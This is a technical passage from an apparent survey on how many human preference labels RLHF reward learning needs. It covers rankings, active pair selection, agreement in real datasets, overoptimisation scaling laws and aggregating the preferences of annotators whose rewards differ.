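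Their simulation agrees with the asymptotic theory. They drew the features and weights from a three-dimensional Gaussian distribution and fitted between 10 and 500 rankings. Both estimates converged for K = 4 and K = 9. The full-likelihood estimate had the smaller error, and its advantage was greater at K = 9.

### What a ranking is worth

Neither finite-sample bound improves as K grows. The Fisher information shows how much it should improve in the simplest case, when all K answers are about equally good. One pick from m remaining answers is then worth 2(1 − 1/m) independent comparisons spread evenly over the K answers. Adding up the picks gives

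2(K − 1 − 1/2 − … − 1/K)

comparisons for the whole ranking. The same calculation gives the cost of splitting.

| Answers ranked | Pairs in the ranking | Worth in independent comparisons | Extra rankings needed if split |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 0% |
| 4 | 6 | 3.8 | 6% |
| 7 | 21 | 8.8 | 12% |
| 9 | 36 | 12.3 | 14% |

The value of ranking K answers grows roughly in proportion to K, while the number of pairs grows as K². InstructGPT's shortcut does little harm for rankings of these sizes.

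Most of the gain comes from ordering the answers. Naming only the best of K answers is worth less than two comparisons, however large K is. Saha and Gopalan (2018), in *PAC Battling Bandits in the Plackett-Luce Model*, prove a general version for finding a nearly best answer among A. When the annotator reports only the winner, the best possible number of rounds is of order (A/ε²) log(1/δ) for every subset size. If the annotator ranks the top m, their lower bound is smaller by a factor of m. *Active Ranking with Subset-wise Preferences* (2018) gives algorithms that achieve this factor when the task is to rank all A answers, and *Combinatorial Bandits with Relative Feedback* (2019) finds the same pattern for the total loss during learning.

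These counts treat a ranking as one request, though it takes longer than a comparison. Ranking seven answers takes less reading than making 8.8 comparisons of fresh pairs, which would involve about 18 answers. But sorting seven answers is harder than comparing pairs. Zhu and colleagues cite psychological research that recommends at most seven options, and the Plackett-Luce model does not account for annotators becoming less careful as the list gets longer.

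### Choosing which answers to rank

Lee, Yi and Oh (2025), in *Preference-based Reinforcement Learning beyond Pairwise Comparisons*, prove a policy guarantee that improves with the length of the ranking. In each round, their algorithm, *M-AUPO*, receives a prompt and chooses the subset S_t of at most K answers whose rewards are most uncertain on average. An annotator ranks these answers, and the algorithm updates the weights with a gradient step whose computation does not grow with the number of past rounds. After T rounds it returns the greedy policy, whose loss is measured in plain reward.

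The average uncertainty of the chosen subset is at least that of the pair that determines the loss, which consists of the best answer and the answer the final policy gives. Ranking |S_t| answers reduces the uncertainty about |S_t| times as much as the average suggests. Because d features can supply only a limited total of uncertainty, the average has to fall faster when subsets are larger. This gives a loss of order

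(d/T) √(Σ_t 1/|S_t|) + d²e^(6B)/T,

leaving out logarithms, for the version that splits rankings into pairs. Here B bounds the length of θ*, features have length at most 1, and K² must be at most of order Bd. With the full likelihood, the second term has an extra factor of K⁴.

If every subset has K answers, the first term is d/√(KT), so reaching a loss of ε takes about d²/(Kε²) rankings. The algorithm may choose smaller subsets, and then the guarantee improves less.

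The paper's lower bound is d/(K√T). Lee and colleagues say at one point that it matches the upper bound when every subset has K answers, but in that case the two differ by a factor of √K. The upper bound probably has the right power of K, because a ranking consists of K − 1 picks and each adds Fisher information with a trace of at most 1. The total is therefore at most K − 1 and cannot grow as K².

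Lee and colleagues also conclude that the exponential dependence on the reward range in earlier work comes from loose proofs. Their analysis removes it from the leading term of the bound, but a factor of e^(6B) remains in the second term. With B = 1 and K = 5, the leading term is larger only when ε is below about 0.0005. Above that, the bound is about 400d²/ε rankings. Their result is compatible with Li and Yan's examples, in which a weak opponent delays learning for exponentially many rounds, because those examples concern the early rounds that the second term covers.

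In a simulation with 5 features, 100 answers and 200 rounds, the loss fell as K rose from 2 to 10. Lee and colleagues also used two public datasets, TREC-DL and NECTAR, with 5,000 prompts from each, 2,048 features and a reward model in place of annotators. The table shows the final losses, which they rescaled for the public datasets to make the results comparable.

| Method | Simulation, K = 5 | TREC-DL, K = 3 | NECTAR, K = 3 |
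|---|---|---|---|
| Best estimated answer against a random one | 0.13 | 0.33 | 0.21 |
| Random subset of K | 0.07 | 0.29 | 0.21 |
| M-AUPO | 0.02 | 0.22 | 0.17 |

The random subset is the fairest baseline for judging how M-AUPO chooses answers, since the method in the first row gets only one pair per round. M-AUPO's advantage over the random subset is large in the simulation and moderate on the public datasets.

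### The least-covered pair

Zhu and colleagues describe a simple rule for choosing which pair to ask about next. It selects the pair whose feature difference u has the largest value of uᵀV⁻¹u, where V = Σ u_i u_iᵀ is the sum over past comparisons, or n times the matrix M. When compared answers are of similar quality, the variance of the estimated reward gap is about four times this value.

In the earlier example, 90 of the 100 comparisons differ by one unit of accuracy and 10 by one unit of politeness, so V has 90 and 10 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. A new pair that differs by one unit of accuracy scores 1/90, or 0.011. A pair that differs by one unit of politeness scores 0.1, so the rule selects the politeness pair. It keeps selecting such pairs for 80 labels, until both diagonal entries are 90. Collecting pairs in the old proportions would take another 800 labels to measure politeness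 equally well.

In the bound dΛ²/ε² for fixed comparisons, the even design lowers Λ² for politeness from 10 to 2, so 180 labels in total achieve the same accuracy as 900 did. The dependence on ε does not change. If the pairs had been evenly spread from the start, the rule would not have reduced the number of labels needed.

Liu and colleagues relate such rules to the classical theory of experimental design. A *D-optimal design* maximises the determinant of the information matrix V, which shrinks the volume of the confidence ellipsoid. Adding u multiplies this determinant by 1 + uᵀV⁻¹u, so repeatedly choosing the least-covered pair builds such a design greedily. In the example, one label on politeness would raise the determinant from 900 to 990, and one on accuracy would instead raise it to 910.

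As with REGIME, the choice of questions depends on features and not on labels, so a developer can choose a whole batch in advance. In *Efficient Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2025), an agent collects many pairs of trajectories without labels, and a D-optimal design then selects the pairs for people to compare. Du, Winnicki and colleagues (2024), in *Exploration-Driven Policy Optimization in RLHF*, also find that an agent needs labels for only a small fraction of its experience.

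Liu and colleagues add that a developer can choose the annotator as well as the pair. If annotators share a reward but differ in how carefully they label, a label from annotator j on two nearly equal answers carries information proportional to β_j², where β_j measures that annotator's care. One such label from an annotator with β = 2 therefore carries as much information as four from annotators with β = 1.

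### When a near-tie matters more than uncertainty

A wide confidence interval for a reward gap does not need narrowing if it excludes zero. If the gap lies between 1 and 5, the better answer is already known, whereas a gap between −0.1 and 0.2 is still undecided. Zhao and Jun (2026) build their method on this observation in *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning*. Given a fixed collection of answer pairs with feature differences z, they aim to identify the better answer in every pair with probability 1 − δ.

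If θ* were known, the best share λ_z of labels for each pair would minimise

max_z ‖z‖_{H(λ)⁻¹} / |zᵀθ*|, where H(λ) = Σ λ_z p_z(1 − p_z) zzᵀ

and p_z is the probability that the first answer in pair z wins. A *G-optimal design*, the basis of the two-round DPO sampler described earlier, leaves out the denominator and so treats all pairs alike, however large their reward gaps. Suppose there are two pairs, one differing only in accuracy with a reward gap of 2 and the other only in politeness with a gap of 0.2. Zhao and Jun's criterion gives the second pair about 98% of the labels. The G-optimal design splits them evenly and needs nearly twice as many.

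Their first algorithm approximates this allocation as labels arrive. The number of labels it needs depends on the problem's gaps, and the leading term of that number matches a lower bound up to a constant that depends on the reward range. A second, greedy algorithm is easier to run. On synthetic data and real preference datasets, both algorithms produced reward models that were more accurate and better at selecting the best of several answers than those from earlier algorithms.

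A policy loses little by confusing two answers with nearly equal rewards, so ordering every pair correctly is a stricter goal than learning a good policy. Zhao and Jun reply that a reward model should rank all answers correctly, not just find the best one.

### Measured savings

*ActiveUltraFeedback* (Melikidze, Schneider and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest measured saving. For each prompt, 30 open-weight language models each write an answer. An ensemble of small networks estimates every answer's reward and the uncertainty of that estimate, and a selection rule picks two answers for comparison. The ensemble trains on each new batch of labels before the next selection.

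Two new rules did best, and both are designed to pair answers that differ widely in quality. *DeltaUCB* picks the pair whose reward gap could be largest within the confidence bounds. *Double reverse Thompson sampling* draws two plausible reward functions and pairs the best answer under one with the worst under the other. Models trained on the resulting data matched or beat models trained on data from fixed selection rules, with as little as one-sixth of the annotated data. A large language model supplied the labels, so it is still unknown how many human labels these rules would save.

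The success of large gaps seems to contradict Zhao and Jun's preference for near-ties and the principle that a nearly certain label carries little information. The new rules also outperformed one that picks the most uncertain pair regardless of quality, much like choosing the least-covered pair. The theory measures how precisely the labels determine r*, whereas the experiment also measures how well a model performs after training on the pairs. A clear contrast may improve the model even when the label was predictable. One baseline in the study requests no labels and assumes that an answer from a 32-billion-parameter model is better than one from a 0.6-billion-parameter model of the same family. Melikidze and colleagues report that this baseline works well only with DPO.

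*Random Is Hard to Beat* (2026) reports the opposite result for online DPO, where active selection had little or no advantage over random sampling. It tested one strategy, which chose prompts by entropy and then filtered pairs by their estimated reward gap, on models of up to 7 billion parameters. The paper suggests that selection has less to improve because pretraining already gives these models strong priors. The set of candidates may also matter, because selection cannot save many labels when the available pairs are about equally informative. Answers sampled from a single policy tend to resemble one another, while thirty different models offer 435 varied pairs for each prompt.

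## How the bounds compare with real preference datasets

Researchers can use a preference dataset to test whether the predicted rate matches the measured curve, whether the constants predict how many labels a developer needs, and whether annotators share one reward. Evidence for one of these is weak evidence for the others. For example, a reward model can improve smoothly on labels from people who firmly disagree with each other, and a bound can match the shape of the curve and still be a million times too large.

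### Where the labels come from

OpenAI trained the reward model for InstructGPT on rankings of answers to 33,000 prompts, as Ouyang, Wu and colleagues describe in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022). About 40 contractors ranked between 4 and 9 answers per prompt. The rankings contain between 200,000 and 1.2 million pairs, but by the Fisher information calculation in the previous section, they are worth only 125,000 to 410,000 independent comparisons. Because pairs from the same ranking share answers, the reward model overfitted in a single pass over the data when the developers shuffled all the pairs together, so they kept the pairs from each ranking together.

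A year later, *Llama 2* (2023) reported 1,418,091 human comparisons that Meta had collected in weekly batches, using answers from its latest models. Open datasets brought the total to 2.9 million comparisons, more than a third of them from the question-and-answer site StackExchange.

Recent open datasets differ widely in who supplies the labels. For *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025), Wang, Zeng and colleagues at NVIDIA recruited over 6,400 annotators and barred them from using language models. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (Liu, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) trained reward models on 26 million pairs selected from a pool of 40 million. People checked a small part of the data, and language models and reward models labelled or filtered the rest. For *WorldPM* (2025), Wang, Lin and colleagues used 15 million pairs of StackExchange answers and treated the answer with more net votes in each pair as the preferred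 one. These labels come from people, but the voters weren't asked to compare the two answers in a pair.

| Dataset | Pairs | Source of labels | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| InstructGPT | 0.2 to 1.2 million, from 33,000 rankings | About 40 contractors | 73% |
| Llama 2 | 1.4 million, plus 1.5 million from open datasets | Meta's annotators for the 1.4 million | Higher for clearer differences |
| HelpSteer3-Preference | 40,476 | Over 6,400 annotators, 3 to 5 per pair | κ = 0.89 after filtering |
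| Skywork-Reward-V2 | 26 million | Mostly models, guided by human labels | Models match human labels on 93% of objective and 84% of subjective pairs |
| WorldPM | 15 million | StackExchange votes | Net votes do not show it |

### What agreement rates imply

Suppose annotators share a reward and err independently. If the first answer in a pair wins with probability p, two annotators agree with probability p² + (1 − p)² = 1 − 2p(1 − p). A label's information about the reward gap is p(1 − p), so the average information per label is half the disagreement rate. InstructGPT's training labellers agreed 72.6% of the time, so the average was about 0.137, a little over half the maximum of 0.25.

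Agreement between annotators also limits the accuracy a reward model can reach. A perfect reward model predicts the likelier label for each pair. With 72.6% agreement, it would be right between 73% and 84% of the time, depending on how much the probability of that label varies from pair to pair. Ouyang and colleagues measured accuracies of 72.4% on labellers whose data was used in training and 69.6% on a held-out group. If the test pairs were similar to those used to measure agreement, the models may have been close to the limit. An accuracy of 70% does not mean that the learned reward is wrong about 30% of pairs, because even a perfect model's predictions would not match every label.

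A majority vote gives a rough check of the noise model. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), single labellers agreed with OpenAI's researchers 72% of the time, and the majority of three labellers agreed with them 77% of the time. Under the Bradley-Terry model, with every pair equally hard, the majority should agree with them 78% of the time. But firm opposing opinions would give the same figures, as with the 55% split in the first section. The paper's figures for agreement among the researchers are more informative, because they agreed on 65% to 80% of comparisons, depending on difficulty, but on about 95% of those they had discussed. For summaries, at least, much of the disagreement seems to have been error or oversight that discussion could resolve.

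For open-ended requests, there is direct evidence against treating all disagreement as noise around one reward. *Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) examined individual labels from two datasets, MultiPref and HelpSteer2. Agreement, measured by weighted κ, was 0.268 for MultiPref and 0.389 for HelpSteer2. This measure is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, and it penalises large disagreements more. Annotators diverged on 39% of pairs in MultiPref and 24% in HelpSteer2, leaving out those where everyone saw a tie or only a slight difference. In samples read by hand, factors such as length, style or an ambiguous prompt influenced over 75% of the disagreements. Errors in the answers played a part in only 14% of disagreements for MultiPref and 24% for HelpSteer2.

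The much higher κ of 0.89 for HelpSteer3-Preference comes partly from filtering. Wang and colleagues kept the three labels per pair that agreed best and dropped the pair if even those differed by more than two points on a scale from −3 to 3. Similar filtering raised κ for helpfulness from 0.465 to 0.706 in *HelpSteer2* (2024), whose developers removed outlying labels and unreliable annotators. A κ computed after filtering measures agreement among the remaining labels, so it is weak evidence of how often people agree. Filtering also hides some of the human effort, as the 40,476 pairs in HelpSteer3-Preference required at least 120,000 judgements.

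Liu and colleagues measured how often several labelling methods agreed with the human labels in Skywork's core. Language models alone matched 75% of objective labels and 63% of subjective ones. With human curation and similar human-labelled examples in the prompt, they reached the 93% and 84% in the table. People working without language models matched 81% and 76%. However, the people who made the core labels followed written criteria for each pair and could consult language models themselves, so some of the agreement must come from that shared procedure.

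### Accuracy as labels accumulate

An early fitted curve appears in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022). For a reward model with P parameters and D comparisons about helpfulness, held-out accuracy was roughly

0.72 + 0.007 log(P/10¹¹) + 0.015 log(D/80,000).

If the logarithms are natural, ten times as many comparisons add about 3.5 percentage points to accuracy. The formula can only hold over a limited range, because annotators' noise limits how high accuracy can go. It did not hold on a dataset of summaries, where behaviour changed sharply between models with a few hundred million parameters and those with a few billion.

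The accuracy of *Llama 2*'s reward models was still rising when Meta finished collecting data. The helpfulness reward model correctly predicted 80.7% of labels when annotators had called one answer significantly better, but only 54.7% when they had called the difference negligible. The Bradley-Terry model predicts this drop in accuracy.

Experiments on larger datasets have since shown that more labels help on some tests but not others. WorldPM's models had between 1.5 and 72 billion parameters. On tests with deliberately flawed answers, their loss fell as a power of the amount of data. On tests with verifiable answers, the 72-billion-parameter model improved throughout, while the smallest model improved on none of them. On tests of subjective preference, no model kept improving. Wang and colleagues suspect a conflict over style, because the models came to rely less on length while some evaluators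 favoured longer answers. If so, the models were learning the reward of StackExchange voters, which differs slightly from the reward that the tests measure, and collecting more votes would not remove the difference.

The WorldPM paper also reports results for reward models fine-tuned on three smaller datasets. Those that started from an ordinary 7-billion-parameter model predicted human preferences from a public chatbot site with 63.3% accuracy after 7,000 pairs, 63.2% after 100,000 and 66.2% after 800,000. The one that started from WorldPM reached 64.9% after 7,000 pairs, so WorldPM's training on votes replaced some of the deliberately collected comparisons. The three datasets differ in source as well as size, and GPT-4 labelled the middle one, so these figures don't isolate the effect of dataset size.

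Skywork's experiments varied quality and quantity separately. Adding 12 million uncurated pairs did not improve on the model trained on the small seed dataset, while adding curated pairs kept raising the average benchmark score. With about 290,000 curated pairs, an 8-billion-parameter model beat the best earlier open model, which had 70 billion parameters. In one round of curation, filtering by language models alone added 0.1 points and filtering by people added 2.3. The n in the theory counts labels that all follow the same noise model, and the number of rows in a dataset can be a very poor substitute for it.

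### Policy quality and overoptimisation

*Llama 2* treated gains in reward-model accuracy as carrying over directly to the policy. Later results make this doubtful. Liu and colleagues found that as scores on RewardBench, a standard accuracy test, rose from about 80 to over 90, scores on other tests sometimes rose and sometimes fell. Some of those tests require picking the best of many answers, which is closer to what training does. *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (2026) evaluates the policies themselves after training them by online DPO.

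The classic measurements of policy quality are in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022). A reward model with 6 billion parameters stood in for people and labelled 100,000 comparisons. Smaller "proxy" reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, learned from those labels, and the policy was then optimised against a proxy. With d as the square root of the KL divergence from the initial policy, the true reward followed

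- d(α − βd) when the method picked the best of many sampled answers by proxy reward, and
- d(α − β log d) under reinforcement learning.

In the first case, the true reward peaks at α²/(4β) when d = α/(2β), and further optimisation lowers it, a decline called *overoptimisation*. Both coefficients varied smoothly with the size of the proxy.

They varied less cleanly with the amount of data. Proxies of every size did little better than chance below about 2,000 comparisons, and all of them improved above that. Four times as much data gave a substantial gain, but four passes over the same data were no better than one. A KL penalty acted like early stopping and did not raise the true reward at a given divergence. This is compatible with the fast rate, which does not apply to plain reward. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found similar declines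 for DPO and two related methods, so overoptimization also occurs without a separate reward model.

The missing law for data came in 2026. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, start from a simple model in which every answer has an independent Gaussian reward with standard deviation σ. M comparisons involve at most 2M answers, and a fraction p of all answers is relevant to a new prompt. The best of N Gaussian draws exceeds the average by about σ√(2 log N), so the gain in reward from M comparisons is at most

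σ√(2 log(1 + 2pM)).

Limiting the KL divergence to K also caps the gain at σ√(2K), whatever the data. Comparing every pair among √(2M) answers achieves the smaller of the two caps up to a constant factor, even with Bradley-Terry noise. A developer should therefore increase K roughly in proportion to log(pM) as labels accumulate.

To test this, the team used a 70-billion-parameter reward model as the annotator and proxies with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters. They varied the number of comparisons, M, from 600 to 300,000 and recorded the highest true reward on 128 new prompts. For the smallest proxy, a linear fit in √(log M) had an R² of 0.992, against 0.990 for log M, 0.803 for √M and 0.571 for M. With random labels, which reversed a third of the preferences, log M fit slightly better than √(log M) for this proxy. The results are therefore strong evidence for slow, roughly logarithmic growth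 but weaker evidence for the square root. Increasing M 500-fold, from the bottom of the range to the top, raises √(log M) by only 40%.

None of these fitted curves has the shape that the earlier bounds suggest, in which reward approaches a ceiling and the shortfall shrinks like 1/√M. On such a curve, 72% of the total gain would come between 600 and 6,000 comparisons, compared with 41% on the √(log M) curve. If the ten measured points lay exactly on the √(log M) curve, the best curve of the form a − b/√M would have an R² of about 0.89, clearly worse than the logarithmic fits.

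This does not refute the theorems, which only limit how large the shortfall can be. They also assume that the fitted class contains the true reward, and a proxy with 0.6 billion parameters may be unable to reproduce the judgements of a model over 100 times larger. The two theories also differ in what the learner can gain from a new label, because with d fixed features it eventually knows every weight, whereas with independent rewards each new answer is another chance of finding a better one. Aouad and colleagues have not yet tested human labels, and they used the true reward to choose the amount of optimisation, which a developer cannot do.

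### Why nobody can read off the number of labels

To evaluate the linear bound for a real model, a developer would need values for the coverage factor Λ, the reward range and d. When training changes the whole network, d could mean the width of the last layer or the total number of trained weights. Λ depends on the best policy, which is unknown, and the factor for the reward range is a worst case.

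Agreement rates show how loose that worst case is. For rewards between −5 and 5, 1/γ² was 490 million. If the average curvature of 0.137 from InstructGPT's agreement rate could replace γ, the factor would be 53. This substitution is unproven, because the labels may be least informative in exactly the direction that matters, and it assumes a shared reward. Multiplying the earlier figure of 820,000 labels for 2,048 features by 53 still gives 44 million, at least 100 times what InstructGPT's rankings were worth. Tolerating a loss of 1 instead of 0.1 would reduce this to 440,000, close to what the rankings were worth. Nobody has measured the loss or the coverage for InstructGPT, so the formula can be made to fit almost any count.

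One response is to derive bounds from quantities that a developer can compute. In *A Tighter Bound for Reward Learning in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2025) replace the fixed features with the gradient of each reward gap with respect to the model's weights. Unlike the nonlinear bound of Zhu and colleagues, their bound shrinks to zero at a rate of √(d/n), provided that the true reward is in the class, the allowed range of weights is small enough and the data vary in every direction of weight space. A second version can be computed because it expands around the learned weights instead of the unknown true ones.

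A computable bound can still be uninformative. In the linear case without regularisation, the error in the norm of M is at most

(1/ζ) √((d + 2√(d log(2/δ)) + 2 log(2/δ))/n),

where ζ is the smallest curvature over all allowed weights and all pairs in the data. With 2,048 weights, a million comparisons and δ = 0.05, the square root is 0.047. If reward gaps can be as large as 10, ζ is 0.000045 and the bound is about 1,000, far more than any error that could actually occur.

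The theorem of Chen and colleagues requires the smallest eigenvalue of the average outer product of the gradients to be positive. Each comparison adds only one direction to that matrix, so the eigenvalue is zero whenever there are fewer comparisons than trained weights. If all the weights of a proxy with 0.6 billion parameters were trained, at least 600 million comparisons would be needed for the theorem to apply, 2,000 times the largest dataset that Aouad and colleagues used. The condition can be met in practice only if training adjusts far fewer weights.

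## What changes when annotators have different rewards

The bounds so far measure how far a policy falls short of the best policy for one shared reward. If annotators have different rewards, a developer can still pool their labels and fit a single reward, and the estimate still converges at the usual rate. But it may converge to a reward that no annotator has, and the policy that maximises it may serve people worse on average than another policy would. Collecting more labels reduces the estimation error but not the error from pooling.

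### A wrong answer with high confidence

Suppose a prompt has two answers, A and B. For 60% of annotators, A's reward is 0.5 higher than B's. For the other 40%, B's is 3 higher, so B's average reward is higher by 0.9. If each annotator gives one Bradley-Terry label, A wins 0.6σ(0.5) + 0.4σ(−3), or 39% of comparisons. Pooling the labels therefore identifies B as the better answer even though most annotators prefer A, because their preference is so slight that many of their labels go to B.

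If the gaps rise to 2 and 6, B's average reward is 1.2 higher, but A wins 53% of comparisons. The minority already chose B 95% of the time when its gap was 3, so doubling the gap hardly changes its labels. The majority, however, chooses A much more often than before. The pooled reward gap converges to about 0.12 in favour of A.

In this example, more labels make the policy worse. A developer who has no labels and chooses at random loses 0.6 in average reward. With 100 labels, the majority vote picks A 72% of the time, and the expected loss is about 0.87. With 780 labels, it picks A 95% of the time, and the loss approaches 1.2 as the number of labels grows.

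Smaller gaps can also reverse the ranking. If the majority prefers A by 1 and the minority prefers B by 1.6, A wins 50.6% of comparisons, although B's average reward is 0.04 higher. But if the minority almost never chooses A, A wins more than half of all comparisons only if the majority chooses it more than 83% of the time, which requires a majority reward gap of about 1.6.

When there are more than two answers, the result also depends on which pairs annotators compare. If both answers in a pair are drawn independently from one distribution, the pooled estimate ranks answers by their Borda score, the share of comparisons each one wins. *Distortion of AI Alignment* (Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang, 2025) uses this fact.

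### Asking the same person again

With only one label per person, we cannot tell whether people disagree firmly or all slightly prefer A, as with the 55% split in the first section. Repeated labels from each person can distinguish these cases. In *How Many Repeated Pairwise Comparisons Are Needed for Ranking under Heterogeneity?*, Aiyer and Shao (2026) work out how many labels each person must give.

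The obvious method estimates each person's reward gap from d repeated labels and averages the estimates over people. Limiting each estimate to the allowed reward range introduces a bias of order 1/√d, which adding more people does not remove. With this bias, detecting a difference of Δ in average reward takes about 1/Δ² labels from each person.

A different formula nearly removes the bias. If A wins W of a person's d comparisons, the estimated gap is H_W − H_{d−W}, where H_k = 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/k. Its expected value is the sum of the first d terms of the series

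ln(p/(1 − p)) = Σ (p^k − (1 − p)^k)/k,

where p is the probability that this person chooses A. The bias is the omitted remainder of the series, which shrinks exponentially in d. About log(1/Δ) labels per person are therefore enough, and Aiyer and Shao prove that no method can do with fewer, up to a constant. One of their algorithms randomises the number of repeats it uses, so that the average person needs only a constant number.

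With d = 1, the formula is a majority vote. In the example with gaps of 2 and 6, the average over many people still slightly favours A with eight labels per person and switches to B with nine. Stronger preferences require more labels per person, because p is then close to 1 and the omitted terms, which scale like p^d, shrink slowly as d grows.

For m alternatives, the number of people is of order (m log m)/Δ², so the total number of labels is 1/Δ² times a logarithm. On these assumptions, ranking by average reward needs only slightly more labels than learning a shared reward. The important assumption is that people make independent mistakes each time they repeat a comparison. Someone who remembers their earlier answer will repeat it, and the repeats then show which alternative they prefer but not how strongly.

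Repeats of this kind are rare. Aiyer and Shao cite a January 2024 dataset from the chatbot comparison site LM Arena, with 240,000 votes from 90,000 users. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025) presents over 233,000 comparisons from 3,603 annotators in five countries, which is more per person, at about 65 each. But most of an annotator's labels are for different prompts, so learning one person's reward from them requires some structure that links prompts.

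### Choosing what to maximise

A developer who knew everyone's reward exactly would still have to trade people's interests off against each other to choose a single policy. In *Provable Multi-Party Reinforcement Learning with Diverse Human Feedback*, Zhong, Deng and colleagues (2024) consider three welfare functions from economics. Utilitarian welfare is the average reward, egalitarian welfare is the worst-off party's reward, and Nash welfare is the product of all parties' rewards.

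The choice matters a lot in the example. If each person's less preferred answer has reward zero and the policy gives A with probability q, the 60% who prefer A receive an average reward of 2q and the 40% who prefer the other answer receive 6(1 − q).

| Rule | How often the policy gives A | Reward of the 60% | Reward of the 40% | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pooled labels | 100% | 2 | 0 | 1.2 |
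| Utilitarian | 0% | 0 | 6 | 2.4 |
| Nash | 60% | 1.2 | 2.4 | 1.68 |
| Egalitarian | 75% | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 |

Comparisons determine only differences in reward, so setting the less preferred answer's reward to zero was a convention. The Nash and egalitarian policies depend on this choice, but the utilitarian policy does not. Multiplying one party's rewards by a constant can change the utilitarian and egalitarian policies but not the Nash policy.

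Scale is a problem for the utilitarian rule because the size of a person's rewards is inferred from how consistently they choose. If annotators also differ in how carefully they label, the data determine only the product of annotator j's care, β_j, and that annotator's reward. A careful annotator with mild preferences can produce the same labels as a careless one with strong preferences, and collecting more labels doesn't help tell them apart. Fixing β_j = 1 for everyone, as these analyses do in effect, gives careful annotators more weight in the average.

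### Many rewards with few dimensions

Zhong and colleagues assume that each of M parties gives n labels and that party m's reward is linear in d known features, with weights θ_m = Uα_m. All parties share the d × r matrix U, where r is much smaller than d, and each party has its own list α_m of r numbers. Parties may disagree about how much brevity or caution matters, for example, but each party's reward is a weighted sum of the same r qualities.

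Their method fits U and all the α_m together by maximum likelihood, then chooses a policy as pessimistic MLE does, with a welfare function in place of the single reward. In the revised version of the paper, the loss is at most of order

C* √((r² + (d r² log d)/M + log(M/δ))/n),

where C* is the largest coverage factor of any party. The r² is for a party's own weights, which only that party's labels reveal. The term with d is for U, which all Mn labels help to estimate.

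Multiplying by M gives the total number of labels,

(C*²/ε²)(Mr² + d r² log d + M log(M/δ)).

The table evaluates the factor that multiplies C*²/ε² for d = 2,048, r = 5 and δ = 0.05, and leaves out constants.

| Parties | One shared reward | A separate reward for each party | Shared representation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 2,000 | 200,000 | 390,000 |
| 1,000 | 2,000 | 2.1 million | 430,000 |
| 10,000 | 2,000 | 21 million | 760,000 |

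The shared representation has a better bound than separate fits only when the number of parties, M, exceeds about r² log d, which is 190 here. With 10,000 parties, it needs about 1/27 as many labels as separate fits, but hundreds of times more than one shared reward would.

With a single party, r is 1 because one list of weights spans only one dimension. The bound becomes C*√((d log d)/n), which matches the single-reward rate up to a logarithmic factor. If many parties all agree, r is again 1, and the total number of comparisons is about d log d + M log(M/δ). The second term comes from checking each party instead of assuming they agree.

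The original abstract describes a separation between the sample complexities of the multi-party and single-party problems, but the revised abstract does not. In the original theorems, both the upper and lower bounds contain an extra factor of M. For utilitarian welfare, this factor came from adding up the parties' rewards, so a loss of 0.01 for each of 100 parties counted as a loss of 1. The revision averages the rewards, which removes the factor. The remaining extra requirements are that each party must supply its own labels and that the data must cover the chosen policy for all parties.

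The original error bound also requires n to be much larger than d. With 2,048 features, each party must then give many thousands of labels. A "party" therefore has to be a large group whose members are again assumed to share one reward.

In a simulation, 24 parties in three clusters compared answers to three prompts, with d = 24 and r = 3. The joint method had a smaller loss than separate fits at every sample size from 150 to 3,000 labels per party. Pooling left a substantial gap throughout, even when every party had equal total weight, so unequal label counts did not cause the gap. Zhong and colleagues built the clusters so that no single reward could represent them, so the simulation illustrates the theory but does not show how large the gap is in real data.

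### Personal models and clusters

A developer who can serve each person a different policy avoids the choice between welfare functions. Park, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *RLHF from Heterogeneous Feedback via Personalization and Preference Aggregation*, analyse this case with a similar shared representation. For M people with n labels each, the squared loss of person i's own policy is at most of order

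C_i² (d r²/(Mn) + r²/n),

leaving out logarithms and the reward range. C_i measures how well the data cover that person's best policy. Again, everybody's labels contribute to the shared term and only person i's labels reduce the personal one. A newcomer can reuse the fitted representation, and then only their r personal weights remain to be learned.

Setting M = 1 forces r = 1 and gives a loss of order C√(d/n), which matches the single-reward rate except for logarithmic factors and the dependence on the reward range. The number of labels grows faster with the range here because, by the paper's definitions, its shared term contains a factor of 1/γ⁴, where Zhu and colleagues have 1/γ². For rewards between −1 and 1, that factor is about 8,200 instead of 91.

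The lower bound for personal policies is of order Λ√(r/n), where Λ is again a coverage factor and n is the number of labels from each annotator. For an annotator with 65 labels and r = 5, √(r/n) is 0.28, however many other people take part.

Each person needs to give fewer labels if people fall into K groups whose members have nearly the same reward. Park and colleagues fit K rewards at once and assign each person to the reward that best explains their labels. Using more groups makes the estimates noisier but brings each person's reward closer to their group's. With n labels per person, the bound on the average loss shrinks only like n^(−1/4), so the number of labels each person must give to guarantee an average loss of ε grows as 1/ε⁴.

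When K = 1 and all annotators share one reward, the method is ordinary pooled estimation, so the single-reward rate of 1/√(Mn) applies. This bound still shrinks only like n^(−1/4), and adding people hardly improves it. The weakness is therefore in the proof, which has to cover every possible assignment of people to clusters.

The one small test of clustering among these sources is inconclusive. In *Exploring Re-inforcement Learning via Human Feedback under User Heterogeneity*, Shashidhar, Mishra and Kotecha (2026) split 21 annotators of the TL;DR summaries into two groups. A pooled reward model correctly predicted 52.1% of held-out labels, and the two group models 53.2% and 52.7%. All three are close to chance, and the paper gives no error bars.

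### Combining personal rewards

For a single policy, Park and colleagues combine the fitted rewards with

(1/α) log((1/M) Σ exp(α r_i)),

which is the average reward in the limit α = 0, approaches the lowest reward as α falls and the highest as it rises. The guarantee again has a shared term and a personal one.

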